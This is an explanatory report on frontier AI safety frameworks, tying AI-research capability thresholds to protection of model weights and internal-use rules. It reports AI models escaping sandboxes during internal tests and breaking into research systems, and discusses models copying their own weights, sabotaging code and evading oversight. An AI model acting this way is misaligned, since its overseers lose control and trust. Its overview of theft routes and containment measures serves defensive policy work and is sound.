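# Automated AI research as a trigger for stronger company security, and whether regulation should cover AI models used inside companies

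## Company safety frameworks, model theft and internal use: the background

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish policies called frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and commits to stronger protections once a model has them. One of these abilities is AI research. Several companies promise to guard a model more closely against theft once it can do much of the work of making better models.

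The promise concerns a period that the public rarely sees. After a developer finishes training a model, its own researchers start using it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Customers get access weeks or months later, and sometimes ordinary customers never do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of that model widely on 24 February 2026. The model had shown signs of unusually strong general abilities during training, so for the first time the company held a model back from staff for a 24-hour review, to check that it would not damage the internal systems it would work on. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then it decided against general release and gave access only to a small group of partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work.

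*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that leading companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an experimental limit on this practice that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The limit was new, which suggests that such use could otherwise begin within two weeks of training.

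### What a thief would take

A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. For the most advanced models, this takes enormous amounts of computing power, while running the finished model takes far less. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can therefore use the model without paying to train it.

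A thief who copies a model's weights also escapes most of the safeguards the developer applies to customers' use. The developer can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts only on systems it controls, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place, and it cannot recall the copy.

Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of weights exfiltration. An outside hacker or an employee could do it, and in principle so could the model itself, if it can get past the controls around it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) classed both theft by people and escape by the model as "containment risks", the risks of merely possessing a powerful model. Its examples were a stolen model that helps someone produce weapons of mass destruction and a model that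 escapes during internal use. The policy distinguished these from "deployment risks", which come from active use. A developer that never releases a model therefore still faces all of the containment risk, although it avoids the risk from customers.

The protection a company needs depends on who is trying to break in. In 2023, Anthropic promised to secure the more dangerous models it expected next so that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them, and states could do so only at significant expense. RAND, a research organisation, has since created a common scale, from SL1 to SL5, that grades protection by the strongest attacker it should withstand.

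### Test, threshold, safeguard

Safety frameworks follow an if-then rule. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that it defined in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must put a specified safeguard in place. The link between the threshold and the required safeguard is called the trigger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, sketches a test of how much a model helps people plan the development of a dangerous biological agent. The test compares how well people do with a search engine alone and with a search engine plus the model. The framework rates a model "Medium" if it helps existing experts create a known threat, and "High" if it gives the same kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. The "Critical" level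 includes models that help anyone at all create such a threat.

OpenAI had to harden its security against exfiltration by the time a model reached the High grade, and it could not release the model until other protections had reduced the remaining risk to Medium. It could not make a model at the Critical grade more capable until protections had reduced the risk to High.

OpenAI measured the risk before and after adding protections. It based release decisions on the risk after protections, because customers use the model with its refusals and monitoring in place. It based security decisions on the risk before protections, because a thief could easily remove them.

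A case from August 2026 shows this kind of trigger in practice. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights, restricted network access, and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the stricter rules. OpenAI took these steps on a preliminary finding, before it had settled the model's classification.

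### How the frameworks began

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. It loosely modelled its "AI safety levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at the second level. It defined the third level but not the higher ones, and promised to write the tests for each level before training models of the level below. It also pledged to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safety measures.

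OpenAI followed with its own framework on 18 December 2023 and listed AI research among the dangers. A model that could conduct AI research fully autonomously would be rated Critical, because OpenAI thought it might set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which a system improves itself and so gets better at improving itself further.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) named machine-learning research as one of four areas of risk, alongside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. They worried that a model good at such research could help spread other dangerous models, or advance AI capabilities faster than anyone could manage. They planned "early warning" tests to give notice before a model reached a threshold. They also acknowledged that protective measures can slow innovation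 and keep useful abilities from people who would benefit, a drawback that supporters of strict security sometimes overlook.

In the same month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers, agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve policies published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on release and eleven describe security for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds, which define the point at which a dangerous ability calls for more safeguards. Six list AI research or self-improvement among the dangers they cover.

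Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, so the pledges of 2023 are a poor guide to what a company has committed to today. Anthropic's policy is now in its third version. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

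### Three kinds of safeguard

The word "safeguard" covers three different jobs, and arguments about AI security often slide from one to another.

Security against theft keeps a model's weights under the developer's control. OpenAI's examples in 2023 were a short list of named people with access, an approval process for anyone else, and computing environments that restrict what can leave them. These measures matter as much for an unreleased model as for a released one.

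Safeguards against misuse limit what customers can get from a model through the ordinary service. In 2026, Anthropic sold two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the underlying models are identical, but Fable 5, the version for general use, does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry. Such restrictions protect the public from customers with bad intentions but do little to stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model.

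The remaining kind deals with a model that acts against its developer's wishes, possibly with no thief or malicious customer involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger as loss of control, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers respond by testing whether a model pursues the aims they intended (alignment tests), running it in closed environments cut off from other systems (sandboxes), and monitoring what it does. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is an example of this kind.

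A model that copies its own weights to an outside server is a problem of both theft and control, and a good sandbox helps with each. Usually, though, solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A company could fully protect its weights from foreign spies and still have an internal model that secretly sabotages the code it is allowed to edit.

Internal use does not fit neatly into these categories. Anthropic's 2023 policy applied its deployment safeguards to internal as well as external use, and counted misuse by its own staff among the risks. OpenAI's framework of the same year defined deployment as release "for external impact", so its limits on deployment did not clearly cover use by its own researchers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research,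 on alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and on protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders use it.

### From coding help to full automation

Toner and colleagues define automated AI research as any use of AI that speeds up the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems more capable. The most extreme form is full automation, where AI systems drive the whole process.

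They divide the work in between into four levels. The lowest is software and hardware engineering, which includes writing code, finding bugs and managing clusters of computers. The second is running experiments and analysing the data. The third is proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them, and the highest is strategy, which means choosing which directions deserve people and computing power. The lower two levels are roughly the job of a research engineer, and the upper two that of a research scientist. One participant in the 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading company, described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Nearly all of this extensive automation is at the lower levels.

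By late 2026 AI companies had automated more of their research, though unevenly. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and judged the results, and that AI agents seldom did high-level planning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It is hard to establish how much of this is AI-attributable acceleration, the part due to AI doing research rather than to more staff, money or computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote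 that AI was speeding up the company's research but that nobody could easily say by how much.

Experts also disagree about what will happen as AI automates more AI research. Some workshop participants expected each gain to speed up the next. Others thought that the tasks AI handles well are the ones that are easy to specify and check, so progress will stall on the rest. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence from inside the companies can settle this in advance, since each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other.

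### The two questions

A company that ties stronger security to a model's ability to do AI research assumes that this ability makes the model more dangerous if stolen, and that the company can recognise the ability in time to act. Acting in time is difficult because better security takes a long time to prepare, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first framework. The issue became pressing on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner, who quotes the filing, notes that Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

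Much of what outsiders know about models that a company never releases comes from the company itself. A law that applied only at release would leave the months of internal use to each company's own judgement. Lawmakers have started to respond. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports proposals in California for independent monitors inside AI companies, and a bill in Congress that would recognise catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Openness also carries risks. McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's published findings on the ground that details of what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

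## Why research ability was tied to protection against theft

Someone who steals a model that can do AI research, and has enough computers to run it, gains the equivalent of a research staff. The thief could then use the model to build better ones, including models with dangerous abilities that the stolen one lacked. Nobody can take back a stolen copy, so the model has to be protected from the start. Strong security takes years to build, so a developer that waits until it has such a model will be too late.

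Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this argument most directly. It sets two thresholds for AI research and recommends a level on the RAND scale for each. At the lower threshold, it recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress. Google reasons that a thief could use such a model to move faster towards more powerful models and other dangerous abilities, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. At the higher threshold, it recommends SL4 for a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, because someone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond the other dangers in the framework.

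Google recommends less protection, slightly more than SL2, for models that help people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. The people who would gain most from help with biological weapons have limited resources and are unlikely to be skilled thieves. States might well want to steal a hacking model, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm, so it does not think stricter security is worth hindering innovation. Neither reason applies well to models that can do AI research. The thieves who could best exploit a research model are those with the most computing power, some of which are states with expert hackers. Defences are also hard to prepare when nobody knows which abilities the thief will develop.

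OpenAI gives a different reason, which is mostly about preparation. At the lower of its two thresholds, a model helps each researcher about as much as a capable engineering assistant would. OpenAI treats this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. It asks for stronger security then so that its large investments are well advanced before a model reaches the higher threshold, full automation. OpenAI does not claim that the theft of a model at the lower threshold would be a catastrophe, and its reason would hold even if the first models to qualify were not worth stealing. Even at the higher threshold, the danger it describes is that research moves too fast for oversight to keep up. These reasons come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company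 was rewriting the document in August 2026.

### RAND's five security levels

Google took its levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials, security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, such as guessing passwords, bribing or blackmailing employees, and breaking into a data centre with weapons. It estimates which kinds of attacker could use each method, and bases the measures required at each level on those estimates.

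| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Storage on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
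| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company cannot make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, because a thief needs only one way in. If the main copy of the weights is in a vault but a researcher keeps a second copy on a poorly protected server, the thief will take the second copy. RAND also warned that some effective attack tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

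The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because a leading model's weights can take up terabytes, while the answers it writes are small. If the hardware let out only, say, one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, and the company would have that long to notice. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed on the value of confidential computing but disagreed about output limits, which some considered ineffective and harmful to ordinary use.

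They disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND therefore presented its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and warned against treating them as a complete standard. A company that follows the SL4 list may still be vulnerable to attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

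### How long the preparation takes

In 2024, RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These included moving all copies of the weights to a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up programmes to catch dishonest insiders. But RAND considered SL5, which means protection against the most capable states, impossible at the time, and said the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. Some would need new kinds of hardware, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

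A company that began this work when RAND published its report might therefore finish in 2029. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, less than halfway through that period. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements for AI data centres, was still in its first revision in 2026. Simpler measures may also have lagged. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's SL2 measures rule out. One speaker's remark is weak evidence about the industry, but companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to check.

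A company can put some protections in place quickly, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its work with Astra. Even then, OpenAI had begun introducing its stricter rules while it was still developing the model, according to Help Net Security. Pausing is a useful stopgap for a company that is behind on security, but the company loses the research it had hoped to speed up.

Companies also need to act early partly because theft is permanent. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, but if it can do AI research, the thief can use it to develop a replacement.

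### What a thief could do with the copy

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights also needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, almost anyone could afford to ask a stolen model some questions, but a research programme would cost much more.

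Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and uses 100,000 of them to run copies of its model as researchers, with one copy per chip. A thief with one-hundredth as many chips has 5,000, and can run 1,000 copies if it uses the same share of its chips for them. The thief could run 5,000 copies by using every chip, but would have none left for the copies' experiments.

A thousand researchers would still make a large laboratory, and they could look for software flaws or adapt the model to a dangerous specialty, but they would have great difficulty catching up with the developer. If the developer trains a new model in three months on all its chips, a thief with a hundredth as many would need 25 years to do the same. More efficient methods could shorten that time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing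 power a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, the thief would take almost four and a half years to make up for having fewer chips, and the developer would be improving too. AI researchers might find better methods faster than people did, but they also need chips to test their ideas.

The theft argument is therefore much stronger for a state or a large rival company than for a small criminal group. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author describes as hastily written, similarly argues that a country such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model. But a state that wants the model for its own research does not need customers and may accept costs that a business would not.

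This is a problem for Google's lower threshold, because SL3 should stop criminals and dishonest employees but is not meant to stop states, which are among the attackers with enough chips to exploit a research model. Google defends the lower level partly by arguing that models will speed up research as part of larger systems integrated with a company's workflows. Someone who steals only the weights will lack the tools, code and test results that made the model so productive. The weights alone are therefore worth less, and Google sees less reason to pay for very costly security.

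This argument is reasonable for a model that assists human researchers, but it weakens as models improve, because a model that writes good software can help a thief rebuild the missing tools. A thief who has broken into the company may also be able to take the code. Google does not repeat the argument at its higher threshold, where the model could do a whole team's work and might well be able to recreate the workflow on its own.

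### Other ways to lose the advantage

A developer can keep its model weights safe and still leak the knowledge of how it made them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. A researcher may be able to explain a useful insight in a short conversation. Insights can also leak through code, documents, a conference talk or a screen that a visitor sees. For a rival that already has plenty of chips, an insight may be more useful than the weights, because it can improve every model the rival trains from then on.

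The main way to protect insights is to tell each person only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for insights to match the five for weights, and a company may choose different levels for the two. The highest levels could limit researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to harm productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can secure a file without stopping its staff from talking to one another.

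Automation could make ideas easier or harder to protect. An AI agent records its work in files and logs, which the company can monitor more easily than conversations between people. But a hacker who reaches those files could copy many ideas at once. In either case, a company that responds to automated research by guarding only its weights protects only part of what makes the research valuable.

Outsiders can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 in which attackers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much ability the copying model gains. Distillation is a real objection to relying on weight security for a model on sale, but it matters less for one kept inside a company, because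 attackers can't sign up for an account.

### When rivals are careless

How much one company's security benefits society also depends on what its competitors do. Suppose three companies have equally good research models, and two protect theirs to SL4 while the third stops at SL2. A criminal group that wants such a model will go to the third company. The other two have protected their own businesses, but society is hardly safer. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which introduced the recommended levels, calls this a collective-action problem. In its later framework, Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must commit to SL4.

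The objection is weaker when one company is ahead. Until the others catch up, the best model can be stolen only from that company, so good security there delays its spread. The delay may last only months, but governments and other companies could use that time to prepare.

Dependence on rivals also gives each company an excuse to do less. Google allows itself to use weaker security than it recommends if it matches what others apply to similar models. Spending heavily to guard something a thief can easily get elsewhere makes little sense, and RAND makes the same point about models whose weights are already public. But if every company follows Google's rule, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum that none of them may lower alone.

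### What security cannot do

Security against theft keeps a model in its developer's hands, which is reassuring only if the developer uses it well. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that a company could automate its research in private and gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside notices. Better security would not prevent this and could make it more likely, by keeping rivals from catching up and reducing the number of employees who know enough to raise the alarm.

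Employees with permission to use the model present a similar problem. RAND's SL3 measures should stop an employee from stealing the weights, but one who wants to misuse the model can ask it for help at work. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on which staff may use an internal model and for what purposes. Google considers background checks and access limits sufficient for now against staff who might misuse a model's skill with weapons, hacking or manipulation. A company also can't count on keeping its own government out. RAND mostly assumes foreign spies working in secret, and it warns that protection will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

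A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, may already have the access that a thief would need to gain. Some security measures help stop it from copying itself to an outside server, but Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for that case. A model can also break into systems without anyone stealing its weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models escaped their isolation during internal tests and broke into parts of its own research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face.

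Developers need other safeguards for such cases. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists four safeguards for when AI agents do much of a company's development work, including information security. Under the other three, developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested even as AI takes over those tasks, detect agents that misuse computing power (for instance, by starting unauthorised training runs), and quickly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks the research creates.

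## What each company's threshold says and what security it requires

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each promise extra protection for models that can do AI research, but their thresholds differ enough that a model could meet one company's without meeting another's. OpenAI's lower threshold concerns how much a model helps each researcher, and its higher one concerns full automation. Google looks first at whether AI has sped up progress, then at whether it can do a whole team's work. Anthropic has a single threshold, which it reaches if it could replace its researchers with AI or if its rate of progress doubles.

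### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, gave AI research its own category, "AI Self-improvement". The first version had included it in a wider category called model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI saw a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration of AI research as a separate danger, and it tests for it differently.

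A model reaches the High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how the same researchers worked in 2024. The fixed year is useful because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could speed up a little every few months and never record a large change, even as the gains added up.

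The High level measures how much a model helps researchers, not how fast the company develops new models. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, a model at this level would be worth about 1,000 extra engineers, but the company would not necessarily develop models twice as fast. The model would write code quickly, but experiments would still be delayed until chips were available. OpenAI could therefore reach High well before anyone outside noticed new models arriving sooner.

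For a model rated High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard, and nothing else specific to AI research. A model rated High for biology also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one rated High for cybersecurity needs those plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI doesn't set that condition on internal use for self-improvement, although a model at that level would be helping with research across the company. The closest provision is a "potential response" elsewhere in the framework, which is a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or above, as part of OpenAI's work on models that can act for long periods without direction.

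OpenAI gives two definitions of the Critical level, and meeting either is enough. The first is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because the ability can be detected before its effects are visible. The second is a lagging indicator, based on effects that have already happened. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

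When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had specified none. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. These apply both to models that have reached Critical and to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical or was forecast to do so.

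The halt also applies to Critical models in biology and cybersecurity, so the Astra case of August 2026 suggests how OpenAI might carry it out. The company paused only some of its work with the model, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes efforts to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. A halt might therefore leave some work running, but the finding was preliminary, and OpenAI might respond differently to a firm one.

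OpenAI began rewriting the framework that month but does not appear to have released a new version, so the April 2025 definitions are still the latest.

### What the High security standard contains

OpenAI lists its security controls in Appendix C.3 of the framework. The company must keep an up-to-date account of who might attack it, including its own staff, and how, and use this to decide where to strengthen its defences. It must protect models with overlapping barriers, such as guarded data centres, separate network zones and encryption. It must also follow "zero trust" principles, under which a computer gets no special access just for being on the company's network.

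OpenAI's employees may access only the systems and data their jobs require. They must log in with multi-factor authentication from a company-managed device, and OpenAI must record and review their access. More than one person should approve any change to critical infrastructure. OpenAI must also check its code and suppliers for weaknesses, keep security staff on call day and night, and test its defences by simulating attacks. Outside auditors regularly check the controls, and OpenAI promises to publish a summary of the main findings.

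Many of these practices would be familiar to a bank or a cloud provider. OpenAI points to general standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. It does not name a RAND level or say which attackers the controls should stop. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, but OpenAI does not specify a number of layers and says only that access to models "may require additional approvals". Outsiders can therefore tell what kinds of control OpenAI has promised, but not whether those controls would stop a large criminal group or a state.

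OpenAI's framework applies the same security standard to High models in every category, which weakens the trigger for AI research. OpenAI had already rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity, so the framework would require no additional security if one of them also reached High for self-improvement. The self-improvement threshold changes the security requirement only if a model reaches it before reaching High in another category, or if the model goes on to reach Critical.

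### Google's acceleration and automation levels

Google calls its lower threshold "ML R&D acceleration level 1". A model meets it if Google has used the model to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result. Google gives no figure for "substantially". A model that could greatly speed up research does not meet the threshold if nobody has yet used it for that purpose.

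To reach the higher threshold, "ML R&D automation level 1", a model must be able to do all the work of any team of Google researchers that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost as the people. Progress need not have sped up, so in principle a new model could reach this threshold on the day it finished training, before it had met the lower one.

Google recommends SL3 for acceleration and SL4 for automation. These levels refer to RAND's goals and principles, but Google does not promise the specific measures that RAND lists under each level, and it expects its own measures to change as research on AI security advances. Its examples of measures start at SL2+, a level of its own that it applies to models with dangerous abilities in biology, hacking or manipulation. SL2+ may include checks of training data for signs of tampering, exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers,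 and a team that watches for dishonest insiders.

For SL3, Google would add measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone, harden its systems and stop data from leaving them. For SL4, it would also isolate the model weights, strengthen data-centre security and reduce the ways attackers could get in. Google's examples are no more detailed than OpenAI's list, and in places less detailed. But because Google names a RAND level, an outside expert can ask specifically whether these defences would usually stop the standard operations of a leading state-backed group.

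Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches either research threshold. The company must approve the safety case before releasing the model or using it internally for purposes Google considers high-risk, including automating AI research. It can continue developing the model while the safety case is unfinished. The security condition also applies to development, though Google may accept less than the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate.

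Google has published four versions of these rules, the first in May 2024. The second, in February 2025, introduced the recommended security levels. The third, announced in September 2025, added areas of risk and refined the process for assessing them (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, Google combined AI research and misalignment into one area. It also raised its security recommendation for models that help with weapons, hacking or manipulation to SL2+, closer to its recommendation for research models.

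Version 3.1 also added an earlier warning level. A model reaches this level when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out that it might significantly undermine human control. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use, but it recommends no RAND level at this stage.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

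Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Its nearest equivalent concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic added a research threshold, which a model would meet if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up "effective scaling". Effective scaling counts both the extra computing power used for training and the improved methods that get more out of it.

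Anthropic originally used one threshold for two abilities, doing a junior researcher's job and dramatically accelerating the company's pace, though a model might manage the first long before the second. On 31 March 2025, it split them into separate levels to clarify which abilities would need more than its ASL-3 protections. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered the automated junior researcher, and a higher one covered dramatic acceleration.

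Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold required the ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing model weights. ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's AI safety levels and differs from RAND's SL3. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to give employees only temporary access to the weights, and to require a hardware key and a colleague's approval. Employees' computers would run only approved software, and the company would plant decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders.

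Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 applied its security rules to unreleased models too. If Anthropic trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it had to put them in place before storing the model, or else act promptly to reduce the risk until they were ready.

The same version narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 had to protect against. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

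This reason conflicts with the usual case for linking research ability to security against theft. Anthropic and Google disagree less than they seem to, though, because Google's lower threshold describes a model that has already sped up the whole field, which is worth more to a thief than an automated junior researcher. Still, Anthropic's main requirement at the junior-researcher level was a written case that identified the most pressing misalignment risks and explained how the company had reduced them, not protection against theft.

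On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which had no threshold for the automated junior researcher. Anthropic kept much of AI R&D-4's purpose, however. The current policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, and Anthropic promises regular reports on that risk. Anthropic also suggests in the policy that earlier research thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible, but it does not set any.

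### Anthropic's current test

The latest known version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July, so a newer one may exist. The basic test was still in use in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner describes that threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement.

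Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would have predicted without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that the company has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

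In version 3.0, Anthropic described the test as compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year. Some readers took this to mean that researchers would be twice as productive. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant progress in the abilities of AI systems, which is harder to double than researchers' productivity.

The current policy gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress requires. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain, so a developer that doubles its rate of progress must achieve that in one year.

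Suppose the developer's computing power still only triples, because AI researchers cannot build data centres any faster. Better methods must then supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). Since methods normally become three times as efficient each year, that gain would usually take three years. AI would therefore have to triple the rate at which methods improve to double overall progress. Doubling each researcher's output would probably fall well short, since people and AI systems working on the same problems often get in each other's way or run out of good ideas.

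In version 3.4, Anthropic also settled a difficult case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but help from AI keeps it steady. Although AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend gives little reason to expect that.

### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

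Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that using its model or stealing the weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly equal to SL4. The argument must also cover insiders, including the chief executive, so a company would need rules on internal use that its most powerful people could not easily get around.

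Anthropic would make an exception for companies under a credible common safety regime. They would not have to protect their model weights from one another, so their security could focus on states and others outside the regime.

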